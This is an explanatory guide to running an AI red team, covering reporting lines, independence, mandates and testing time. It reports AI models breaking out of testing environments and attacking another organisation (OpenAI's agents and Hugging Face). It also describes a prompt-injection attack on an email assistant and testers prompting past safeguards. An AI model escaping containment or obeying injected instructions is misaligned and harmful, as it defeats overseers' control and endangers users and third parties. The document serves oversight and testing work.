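# Managing an AI red team: staffing, independence and protecting testers from retaliation

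## What an AI red team does and what its leader answers for

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound, video or computer code in response to a request. Its developers train it on very large collections of existing material and cannot list in advance everything it will produce. The same request can bring different answers at different times, and an odd phrasing can bring out an answer that the developers trained the system to withhold. AI red teaming is the practice of deliberately searching for such failures before users or criminals find them. An AI red team is a group that attacks an AI system as an adversary or a careless user might. A tester is anyone who does that work, whether as an employee, a contractor or an outside expert.

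NIST, the US government's standards agency, defines AI red teaming in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". That definition covers many kinds of testing. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 exercises and methods. Their instructions ranged from "make the AI behave badly" to long lists of defined harms, their testers from lay participants to licensed professionals, and their time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks. Specialists also disagree about whether red teaming has to be adversarial. Most participants at a workshop held by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, thought that it does, but some practitioners also count tests in which nobody plays an attacker. An outsider therefore learns very little from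 a company's announcement that it has red-teamed a product unless the company also says who tested it, for what, and for how long.

The name comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. In Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the American military's formal use of "red team" to the 1960s. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s, when it had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. Computer security also kept "blue team" for the defenders. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommended the method for AI, and Microsoft set up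 its AI Red Team the same year. According to Majumdar and colleagues, few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise.

### Three kinds of testing

Security testing looks for ways an attacker could turn the system against its owner or its users. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that summarises a person's email. A scammer sends that person a message containing a hidden line, which tells the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and display a malicious link. The assistant may well do so, because language models often fail to distinguish their operator's instructions from the text they are processing. Specialists call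 this prompt injection. Security testing also covers ordinary software flaws. The paper's Microsoft team found that a video-processing AI application relied on an outdated component through which an attacker might have reached the company's internal resources.

Safety testers check whether a system will produce harmful content, even when the user intends no harm. To find out whether an average user's innocent request would return a stereotype, Microsoft's testers gave an image generator prompts about "a secretary" and "a boss" without mentioning anyone's sex. They ran each prompt fifty times and labelled the gender of the people in the pictures by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user comes across it than when a determined attacker extracts it, although most AI safety research assumes an attacker.

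Tests for dangerous capabilities examine what a model is able to do at all, for instance whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. The developer names the worrying abilities beforehand. According to the *Frontier Capability Assessments Technical Report* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, the assessment establishes whether the model has any of them and informs later decisions. In a milder case, Microsoft's testers connected a language model to speech software to see if it could carry out a persuasive scam by voice. They first had to use prompts to get past the model's safeguards, so the test was partly a safety test. Capability tests and safety tests are generally hard to separate, and CSET complains that people use "red-teaming" and "capability elicitation", the attempt to bring out everything a model can do, interchangeably.

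For a manager, the differences lie mostly in how easily others can dispute the results. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a traditional security flaw is usually reproducible, explainable and easy to grade. A harmful answer from a model may appear once in fifty attempts, nobody can say exactly why it appeared, and reasonable people may disagree on whether it is harmful. This gives a colleague who would rather not delay a launch much more to dispute. A dangerous capability can put the release of a whole model in question, whereas a security flaw might delay one feature. Judging the answers may also take a biologist or a weapons specialist.

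### From a prompt to a release decision

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend choosing the damage first and working back to the attack. Before typing any prompt, a tester of the email assistant would therefore ask what it can do and where people will use it, and might choose the theft of private mail as the harm to look for. The tester then writes an email containing a hidden instruction, sends it to a test account, asks the assistant for a summary, and sees the malicious link appear.

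A single successful attack is weak evidence because generative systems answer partly by chance, so the tester repeats the attack, varies the wording and notes how often it works. The result is a finding, a documented failure with a severity rating and the steps another person needs to reproduce it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes the company's common scale for this, the "Bug Bar", which sets out categories of flaw and levels of severity. The scale gives testers and engineers shared terms to use when they disagree about a flaw.

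The red team's leader or a senior tester would normally check the report before giving it to the product unit, which builds and ships the product and which executives judge by its launch and sales. An engineer there reproduces the failure, and a product manager decides how soon to deal with it. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the remedies. In Microsoft Research's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Tori Westerhoff, who leads the red team's security, safety and dangerous-capability testing, compared the team to an indicator light and the product developers to the mechanic. Other companies combine the two roles. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work close to it, and found several who both attacked a system and worked out how to repair it.

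After the repair, the tester attacks again. Majumdar and colleagues want companies to track every finding, rank it by risk, fix it and then verify that the fix has not created a new problem. Without these steps, they argue, red teaming is only a performance. The email assistant will probably still carry some risk after the repair, because the known defences against prompt injection, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, reduce the risk but cannot eliminate it. Somebody therefore has to decide how much of that risk the company will accept.

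The release decision is the formal choice to ship, delay or restrict the product. It usually involves people who took no part in the testing. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, with guidance from governance specialists. Often the people deciding must weigh a repair against its side effects. Before Microsoft launched its image generator MAI-Image-1, staff checking it for risks to children noticed that it sometimes drew children when the prompt hadn't explicitly asked for them, such as "people jumping on a trampoline". They made the filter more sensitive. It then blocked some harmless pictures as well, which they judged acceptable for this kind of risk. They might have decided differently if the risk had been of another kind or the launch date closer.

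By the time an executive approves the release, the finding has gone from the tester to the red team's leader, to an engineer and a product manager in the product unit, back to the tester, and on to the release reviewers. At any of these handovers someone can lower the severity, postpone the repair or drop an awkward detail, often for decent reasons. The leader is responsible for making sure the finding is accurate and reaches the people who decide. Companies differ on whether the leader can also hold up a release.

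### Who does the testing

Employees have the best access because they can test a system months before the public sees it and talk in person to the engineer who built it. But they depend on the company for their pay and promotions. A university researcher told Ren and colleagues that insiders tend to look for faults where they know how the developers trained the model, and become less inventive.

Contractors work for a supplier or on a limited engagement, so a client that dislikes their reports can decline to renew the contract instead of dismissing anyone. Outside experts, such as a physician or a chemist who joins for one exercise, risk less because they earn their living elsewhere, but they see only the part of the system that the company shows them. Companies still need such people. Microsoft conceded in a July 2026 post, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, that no single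 internal team can supply all the languages, regional knowledge and technical specialities that the tests now require.

An outside evaluator is a separate organisation that tests a company's models. Some are private firms and others are government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Microsoft reports that over the past year it worked with ten firms on general red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes on subjects such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* distinguishes between independent evaluations of a model, reviews of the company's own methods, and sessions in which subject experts probe the model directly. Outside evaluators mostly supplement a company's own testers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) assigns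 the main assessments to internal teams and has developers bring in third parties "where appropriate".

The developer cannot demote an outside evaluator's staff, but it can deny them access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes safety testing as dependent on the voluntary cooperation of the companies that make the models. Even a cooperative company may allow little time. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the longest continuous access that OpenAI gave any external evaluator before the release of GPT-5 was between two and three weeks. A red team is independent to the degree that the people whose work it tests cannot control the testers' pay, jobs, budget, scope or reports. None of these groups is fully independent. Employees have the most access and, unless the company takes special care,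 probably the least independence.

### Why the job is hard to manage

When a red team does well, its colleagues get more work and sometimes miss a launch, so its success is less welcome than a sales team's. The interviews by Ren and colleagues are the closest look at the pressure this creates, but they need some caution. All 17 people interviewed worked in China, their average age was 26, several were university researchers, and more than half had under a year's experience. The interviews can show what forms the pressure takes but not how common it is.

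Eleven of them described testing that began only after the software was complete, when any serious finding means expensive rework, and four described testing just before release. On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the defenders ought to win, to save trouble later. Another tester attacked a weather-forecasting system with invented disasters. The managers first thought they might use the stories for social media promotion, then grew furious and ordered a halt. At a company that makes a virtual try-on application, staff joke that the product director and the red team are always on opposite sides. Differences in rank make matters worse, as on one government project where six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers.

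The leader cannot easily answer this pressure by proving the team's worth. CSET notes that red teaming can show that a flaw exists, but never that none does. If the testers find nothing, the system may be sound or the testing may have been poor, and the two look the same from outside. Executives may still want a clean result to show others. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) observes that red teaming offers reassurance to the public, governments and investors, which is awkward to expect from people whose job is to find faults.

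The work is also confidential, which CSET considers understandable because details of the tests can expose proprietary data and help attackers. But secrecy leaves testers with little to show a future employer. It also keeps outsiders from knowing whether a manager dealt with a finding or buried it. A tester who suspects that a finding was buried has few people to turn to and may fear retaliation, meaning harm to their job, pay, duties or reputation for raising the concern.

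Testers also have to read threats and look at violent or pornographic images to judge them. Bullwinkel and colleagues have automated much of their testing but still want people to make these judgements, and they warn that testers may see a disproportionate amount of disturbing content. Most of the companies that Ren and colleagues heard about offered no formal psychological support.

The leader of an AI red team first has to settle where the team will sit in the company and whom it will report to, because later arrangements depend on who can overrule them. The next step is to define the team's powers: what it may test, with what access and for how long, and what say it has over release. After that, the leader can hire and decide how much work to leave to contractors and automated tools. Once people are at work, the leader has to look after their health and morale and make sure that testing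 does not expose them to lawsuits, prosecution or a ban from the service they are testing. Finally, the leader has to protect testers who report dangers the company would rather not hear about. Before the first serious report arrives, the leader needs to know how such disputes have gone at other companies and what the law protects, and needs a procedure for handling reports, with rules on what testers may tell outsiders.

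## Deciding where the team reports

A reporting line is the chain of managers above a team, up to the executive or board committee that answers for it. Organisation charts show these lines, but they can mislead readers about a team's independence. A chart may show a red team as separate from every product unit, even though the team's leader loses half a bonus when a launch slips. It helps to divide independence into parts and identify who actually makes the decisions in each.

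### Six parts of independence

The most obvious consideration is who can dismiss the red team's leader. If the executive who runs the products can, the leader will hesitate to report a severe finding, so the executive will rarely need to dispute one. A company can let one executive appoint the leader and still require someone else, such as the chair of the board's risk committee, to agree to a dismissal.

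Pay can influence a red team without anyone making a threat, so the pressure is harder to notice. An organization can check for it by reading the bonus rules for ties to revenue, launch dates or the product unit's targets, and by finding out whose opinion counts in the annual review. It's worth checking one level up too, because a leader whose bonus has no such ties may report to an executive whose bonus depends on sales.

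Another consideration is who pays for the team's staff, computing time and outside experts. If product units pay for each test, they can order fewer or cheaper ones. Security teams find it hard to defend their spending with figures. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Microsoft Research that boards want to know how much harm a security measure will prevent, and that the field struggles to answer. A red team that has to ask a product unit for money every year will face the same difficulty, and the unit's managers will be less patient than a board.

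Whoever chooses the targets can steer the testers towards the sturdier parts of a product. Product managers will always have views on what to test, some of them good, but the team's independence depends on whether its leader can add a target over the managers' objections.

Editing is harder to judge, because engineers ought to correct factual mistakes in a report before it circulates. They shouldn't be able to lower a severity rating or delete a finding. One workable rule is that the product unit can attach a written reply but can't change the testers' text. The version history of a few old reports will show whether people follow the rule.

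Finally, can the leader reach the board without permission? If access requires the chief executive's consent, it is least useful when the complaint is about the chief executive. Regular meetings with a board committee are better than a right to contact the board only in an emergency, because a leader who uses that right is already accusing someone.

### Evidence from auditors and banks

Nobody seems to have tested different reporting lines for AI red teams against each other, so the evidence has to come from other fields. The best of it is about factory pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential must send the regulator a yearly report by an outside auditor, and the plants used to choose and pay these auditors. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed this arrangement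 for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants.

The chosen plants had to accept an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of doing the work properly. Engineers from independent colleges then visited unannounced and repeated a random fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also paid more to the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements.

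Under the old arrangement, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings for these particles fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. The plants responded by polluting less, and the dirtiest ones made most of the reduction.

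Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported differently under each, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors. Before the experiment, Gujarat's rules already let the regulator strike off auditors who cheated and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. These rules did not outweigh the plants' control over hiring and paying auditors.

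Duflo and colleagues introduced their changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They think the changes depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, a plant could still add a bribe to the auditor's flat fee, and without random assignment, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, but the researchers did not randomise that step.

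The temptation is much the same in AI wherever a product unit pays for its own testing, but the remedy is harder to copy. A second engineer can sample the same chimney, get a comparable number and check it against the legal limit. A second red team can confirm a finding, but it would prove little if it found nothing. The regulator in Gujarat also had strong enforcement powers, and about a tenth of the plants had lost their water or electricity at least once in the year before the experiment.

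A red team's leader can still borrow from the design of the Gujarat audits. Somebody outside the product unit can assign testers to products, and a second tester can repeat a random sample of finished tests. Paying testers for each finding would be a mistake. The auditors earned their bonus when their readings agreed with the second measurement, and a bonus for high readings would have given them a reason to exaggerate.

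These auditors were outside firms, but most red teamers are employees. Duflo and colleagues mention a closer parallel, a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang of a credit rating agency. It compared the agency's business-oriented team, which rated complex debt products, with the internal team that monitored the ratings. The monitors judged more accurately, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Sharing an employer evidently doesn't make everyone equally compliant. However, the study covers only one agency, and the monitors may have differed from the raters in other ways.

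Banking offers evidence on rank. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 large American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the country's banking assets at the end of 2007. They scored the strength of each bank's risk management every year, using six components. Four concern the chief risk officer, who is in charge of risk across the bank: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether any independent member of the board's risk committee had experience in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

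Banks that scored well before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, higher returns and lower tail risk during it. Ellul and Yerramilli measure tail risk as the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 11% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, the difference was between 5% and 13%, depending on the statistical model.

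A bank could have a chief risk officer who held little power. Every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, but a year later fewer than half counted that officer among their five best-paid executives. Ellul and Yerramilli take seriously the possibility that some banks appoint risk managers only to satisfy supervisors and leave the power with the traders.

Their study can't show that a senior risk officer makes a bank safer, because a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and promote its risk officer. The banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks afterwards, which is consistent with each bank having a lasting attitude to risk. Further statistical tests suggest that changes in a bank's appetite for risk cannot explain everything, but the authors concede that the effect of the risk officer is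 very hard to separate from that of the bank's own caution.

The evidence from banks applies less well to AI than the evidence from Gujarat. A chief risk officer watches a whole bank, while a red team tests particular products, and no daily share price measures the harm an AI model does. But the result is useful to a leader even if the cautious-bank explanation is right. If a company gives its head of testing low rank and a board committee that seldom meets, candidates for the job can take that as a sign that it is less cautious about risk.

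### Where the team can sit

Many companies organize their risk work by the "three lines" model. The IIA (2020), the professional body for internal auditors, revised the model to cover the board, managers, risk specialists and internal auditors. The first line runs the business and owns its risks. Examples in Radical Compliance's *IIA Unveils New Three Lines Model* are sales, research and product development. The second line consists of specialists in areas such as security, law or compliance. They advise, monitor and challenge the first line, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* by the accounting firm CRI. Internal auditors form the third line and give independent assurance without taking over management's work.

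An AI red team could belong to any of the lines. A team inside a product unit is part of the first line. Its testers hear about a feature while engineers are still designing it, they know how it works, and a repair may take an afternoon. The Chinese companies where Ren and colleagues found testers fixing the flaws they had found come close to this arrangement. But the head of the product unit is likely to control the team leader's job and the team's pay, budget and targets, and to read every report first. This arrangement is reasonable for routine testing but bad for a test that might stop a launch.

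A central security department already has severity scales, procedures for urgent repairs and some practice in giving engineers bad news, and it doesn't depend on any single product. Its weakness is that people who have spent their careers on intruders may neglect the harm that innocent users encounter by accident. When Google presented its AI red team in 2023, it described the team as closely aligned with its ordinary security red teams. Microsoft's AI Red Team is also a central team, and Microsoft Research says the team's testing directly informs the company's top executives. That access is valuable, but it doesn't determine who sets the leader's bonus or who may edit a report.

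Placing the team in a research or safety organisation gives testers colleagues who understand how the developers trained the model, and often lets them examine unfinished versions. Tests for dangerous capabilities need both. In 2025 OpenAI's Preparedness team, which works on such capabilities, was part of an organisation called Safety Systems. The danger is that the head of research may be responsible for both the model and the verdict on it. A safety organisation avoids this if it has its own executive instead of reporting to the head of research.

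Policy departments, which deal with governments and the public, have few launch targets to meet. Testers there can brief officials who want to know what a model can do, and may find it easier to publish. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities, sat in the company's policy division in 2025. However, testers in a policy department are further from the engineers, who may see them as outsiders. The department also has an interest in how the findings look to the public and governments, which can distort a report just as a launch date can.

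The last option is to place the team in a risk or audit function that reports to the board. In principle, this provides nearly all six parts of independence. Banks use this arrangement for financial risk, as the study by Ellul and Yerramilli shows. However, the team tends to lose technical depth and early access, because auditors usually examine work after it is done. If the red team sits inside internal audit, the auditors also can't give the board an independent opinion on the quality of the testing, because they run the tests themselves. A separate risk function, in the second line, leaves internal audit free to give that opinion.

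The details for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are at least a year old, and AI companies reorganise often, so it is unclear from outside where those teams report at the end of 2026. Meta's reporting line is also unclear. Anyone considering a job leading the red team at one of these companies should ask for the current organisation chart and the bonus rules before accepting.

### What European rules ask for

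The European Union has written a version of the three lines into its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The relevant part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to developers of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that this would mean between five and fifteen companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign and has to show by other adequate means that it meets the Act. The EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

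Signatories must say who is responsible for the gravest risks at each level of the company. The chapter describes an allocation that counts as sufficient:

- A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages these risks.
- The executives who run research and products own the risks that their work creates.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work, which includes conducting risk assessments. That executive must not also run research or products.
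- A head of internal audit, or someone comparable, assures the board that the whole arrangement is adequate, with outside help where appropriate.

A company may divide the work differently, but it then loses the presumption that it has complied. Smaller firms face lighter requirements and can, for example, give the oversight to a single board member. The board must also ensure that the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

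Under this scheme, a red team whose results feed into the risk assessments fits best under the monitoring executive and poorly under the head of research. However, the separation is firm only at the top. The testers' incentives come up further down, in a list of examples of a healthy "risk culture", where the European Commission mentions giving staff enough independence to assess risks without bias. A signatory could appoint a fully separate chief risk officer and still let product managers write the testers' performance reviews.

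According to METR, the Illinois law SB 315 will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the following year, which gives the auditor a reason to please the developer. Random assignment removed this incentive in Gujarat. The audit also covers only whether the developer followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe.

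Banks face more exact rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), usually called the Digital Operational Resilience Act or DORA, requires certain financial firms to let testers attack their live systems as real criminals would. A firm may use its own employees for this only if the responsible authority approves. The authority must verify that the firm has set aside enough resources and that the testers have no conflict of interest in designing or carrying out the test. An outside company must also supply the intelligence on likely attackers. At least every third test needs external testers, and the most significant banks may not use internal ones at all.

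*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (European Commission, 2025) requires a firm to have a written policy on internal testers, to review it periodically, and to include criteria for spotting conflicts of interest. The team must have a leader and at least two other members, all of whom have worked for the firm, or for an IT provider in the same group, for the past twelve months. A team that mixes employees and outsiders counts as internal, so a bank cannot meet the requirement for external testers by adding a consultant to its internal team.

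DORA also specifies who receives the report. The testers send it to a small "control team" inside the firm, which manages the exercise and whose members should have access to the management board. The control team must pass it without undue delay to the firm's defenders and to the authority's test managers. Those test managers have followed the test from the start, so they would be able to see if a product manager tried to soften a finding.

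AI developers could copy much of this by having outsiders run every third major test, defining conflicts of interest in writing, and sending each report to a recipient outside the product unit at the same time as the engineers. But they lack an equivalent of the authority that approves testers under DORA. A board committee could fill that role, though with less expertise and more loyalty to the company. DORA's rules also reflect what European legislators and supervisors thought necessary, which is weaker evidence than a measured effect.

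### The case for staying close

Many practitioners would object that this distance makes testing worse. Majumdar and colleagues want red teamers involved when a company first thinks of a product, so they can ask whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never be allowed to do. By the time a finished product reaches a remote team, other people have answered those questions. Majumdar and colleagues also see red teaming as a collaborative exercise in which people admit their blind spots without blame. Engineers are less likely to admit theirs to a team that acts like an inspector.

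Separating the red team from the rest of the company also deprives it of context. Westerhoff, of Microsoft's AI Red Team, told Microsoft Research that colleagues elsewhere in the company know their markets and how customers use the products, and that what they learn while repairing a flaw helps the red team with its next attack. A tester who never meets them may spend a week on an attack that no customer would encounter. Separation probably reduces the team's influence too, since a busy engineer is more likely to act on a warning from someone whose judgement has proved sound before. Even auditors, who have more reason than most to insist on distance, accept part of this. The Chartered IIA's *Explained*, a guide for British and Irish auditors, states, "Independence does not imply isolation."

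However, closeness can also bias testers. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. A tester who has worked closely with the same engineers for a year may sincerely rate a serious flaw as "moderate".

A sensible compromise is to seat the tester with the product unit but have the tester report to the red team's leader, who works outside the unit. The tester attends the unit's design meetings and hears about changes early. The leader hires the tester, writes the performance review, sets the pay and decides when the tester moves to another product. If a product manager disputes a severity rating, the tester can appeal to the leader, who can take the matter to the board's risk committee.

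This arrangement gives the tester two bosses, and the leader will have to ask the product manager how the tester is doing, which brings back some of the pressure. Moving testers every year or two protects their judgement but loses some of the knowledge that justified placing them there. A company with thirty employees may have no executive who is separate from the product, in which case an outside director is probably the best substitute.

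The experiment in Gujarat supports the compromise only in part. Auditors reported more truthfully when the plants they audited no longer chose or paid them. But they visited each plant for about a day, three times a year, so they had little chance to grow attached to anyone there. The experiment did not test whether separate pay can outweigh the attachments formed over months of shared work.

### Two organisation charts compared

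Alder and Birch are two invented companies. At Alder, the red team is a separate Office of AI Assurance with its own floor, and its leader reports to the chief technology officer, who also runs the products. At Birch, the testers sit among the product engineers, but their leader reports to a chief risk officer who runs neither products nor research. A company scores two points for each part of the red team's independence that the product side cannot control, one if control is shared, and zero if the product side decides.

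| Part | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's job | The chief technology officer hires and dismisses (0) | The chief risk officer hires; the board's risk committee must agree to a dismissal (2) |
| Pay | Half the bonus depends on launch dates (0) | The chief risk officer sets pay, with no launch targets (2) |
| Budget | Product units pay for each test (0) | A central fund pays for staff; product units supply computing time (1) |
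| Targets | The leader chooses (2) | The leader and product managers must agree (1) |
| Report | The chief technology officer's staff can change severity ratings (0) | The product unit can only attach a reply (2) |
| Board | Only with the chief technology officer's permission (0) | A meeting with the risk committee every quarter (2) |
| Total out of 12 | 2 | 10 |

Someone who saw only the seating plan would probably think Alder had the more independent team. Alder could raise its score to eight without changing where anyone sits if it took launch dates out of the bonus, limited the product side to attaching a reply, and gave the team's leader a quarterly meeting with directors.

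The totals are rough because they weight every part equally. Ellul and Yerramilli used a statistical method to derive the weights for their six components from data on their banks, but nobody has comparable data on AI red teams. A single weak part can also undermine the others. If Birch let its product managers rewrite severity ratings, its score would fall only from ten to eight, but the risk committee would be reading ratings that the testers had not given.

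Even after its three changes, Alder's chief technology officer could still dismiss the red team's leader. A leader who can win only one concession there should probably ask that any dismissal require the risk committee's consent, because a right to speak to the board is hard to use when the person complained about can fire the leader.

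## Fixing the team's scope, access, time and say over release

The red team's leader needs a mandate, a written document setting out what the team may test, what it must receive and what happens to its findings. A good reporting line makes it hard for a product executive to punish the leader for a severe finding, but it doesn't get the team a finished build to test or oblige anyone to answer its reports. An executive above the product units should sign the mandate, and so should the chair of the board's risk committee if the company has one. The best time to write it is when no launch is near, because nobody knows yet whose product a clause will delay.

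### The mandate, clause by clause

The first clause lists the systems the team covers. Most red-teaming exercises examine a model in isolation, according to CSET, although many of the harms people worry about depend on the system around it. An app may exchange data with a weather service or a search engine, and testing the model alone won't reveal problems in that exchange. The scam against the email assistant might never come up in a test of the bare model, which receives no email. The clause should therefore name whole products and the tools and data they can reach. It should also name the changes that require a new test, such as a new model, filter or connected service, because a red-team result applies only to the system as it was when tested.

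Any exclusion from the team's scope needs a reason and a signature. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked other organisations, including the AI start-up Hugging Face. OpenAI then asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research for an independent analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The choice was defensible because many of the key events fell in that week, but it meant that only OpenAI's own account covered the preceding months. Rep. Greg Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, told the company he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of the investigation.

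The next clause covers versions and access, because a team can spend weeks testing an early version of a model and never see the one that customers get. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI often ran safety tests on earlier "checkpoints", saved stages of a model's training. The company replied that these were basically identical to the released models. The mandate can avoid a dispute over whether they match by requiring a short repeat test on the final build, with a list of everything that has changed since the main test.

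CSET suggests that tests of a model's safeguards should perhaps always include a version without them. If the guarded version refuses a dangerous request and the unguarded one answers it competently, the company is relying on the safeguard and needs to know how strong it is. If neither version can answer, the refusal reveals little about the safeguard. CSET also proposes measuring how much a tester must change a prompt to get past each version's safeguards, for example by counting changed characters or words. If a prompt needed two changed words last month and needs twenty today, the safeguard has probably improved, at least against that attack.

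Testers also need the system's hidden instructions, its logs, accounts with the same permissions as a customer's, and an engineer who will answer questions. Outside evaluators may soon have much of this, and it would be odd for a company's own testers to have less. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving these evaluators embedded access to its systems, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would match the commitment.

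The clause setting a minimum testing time is the most likely to fail, usually because the company counts from the wrong day. The count should start when the team has a working build and all the access it was promised, and it should exclude time spent waiting for repairs. If engineers replace the build with a substantially different one, the count should restart for whatever they changed.

Simple arithmetic helps in arguing for the minimum. Suppose a harmful answer appears in 2% of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that twenty attempts all miss it is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67%. A tester needs 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Software can run those in minutes, but a person still has to think of the attack and judge the doubtful answers, which takes most of the time.

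The severity scale should rate harm separately from frequency, because people tend to confuse the two when a launch is close. Even a failure that appears in only one of fifty attempts will happen about 200 times a day if customers make that kind of request 10,000 times a day. The rating also should not depend on how hard the flaw is to repair, since that affects the schedule but not the harm.

Each level then needs a deadline for an answer and a person who may accept the risk. A mid-sized company might begin with something like this:

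| Severity | Typical harm | Answer due | Who may accept the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Deaths, or the takeover of many customers' accounts | 1 working day | Chief executive, with notice to the board's risk committee |
| Serious | A customer loses money, privacy or health | 3 working days | An executive outside the product unit |
| Moderate | Offensive or misleading output with limited effects | 10 working days | Head of the product unit |
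| Minor | A nuisance | Next release | Product manager |

For each product, the clause should name one person who must respond to findings. If a finding goes to "the engineering team", each member can reasonably assume that someone else is dealing with it.

Accepting a risk means deciding to ship with a known flaw, which companies do routinely and often rightly. A failure to respond to a finding should never count as acceptance. The record should contain the finding as the testers wrote it, the reason for accepting the risk, the name of the person who accepted it and an expiry date for the acceptance. Without an expiry date, an exception made for one launch tends to become permanent.

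The last clause should let a tester or leader who disagrees with a release decision attach a page to the release file. Nobody may edit that page, and the person deciding must read it before signing. This takes little effort and also protects executives, since the file will sometimes show that they were right to go ahead. Testers who fear their own managers still need a confidential channel.

### Pressure from the launch date

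Sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI had cut testing of its newest models from several months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some testers of the later model o3 were given less than a week. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI responded that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and its head of safety systems said that the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

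Most of the critics were anonymous, and comparing the two models is a little unfair to OpenAI because GPT-4 was a large advance with unfamiliar capabilities, and by 2025 software could do in hours what had once taken people weeks. The two to three weeks that external evaluators had with GPT-5 also fall between the extremes in the report. But automation mostly speeds up tests that somebody has already designed. If people needed two months to think of looking for a certain capability, faster software wouldn't necessarily have helped them think of it sooner.

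The Hugging Face breach provides more direct evidence of how a launch date can affect testing. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted by Business Standard, describes emails that two OpenAI employees sent to top executives months before the breach. The employees worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no security protocols.

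The Times saw messages from the exchange that support the employees' account of the warning, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards rests only on their memory. Nothing in the report indicates that the two were on a red team. It is uncertain whether the monitoring they wanted would have prevented the breach.

OpenAI has since conceded part of the criticism, acknowledging in its technical report of August 2026 that it had missed and failed to act on several warning signs (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). Those signs came from the models' behaviour in the weeks before the breach, not from the employees' emails. Twenty House Democrats, led by Casar, complained in October that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter had left out the emails (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). At about the same time, OpenAI announced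 that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the breach more than thirty hours ahead. This gives the two employees' concern some support, although an incident is easier to catch in a replay, when the engineers already know what happened, than live.

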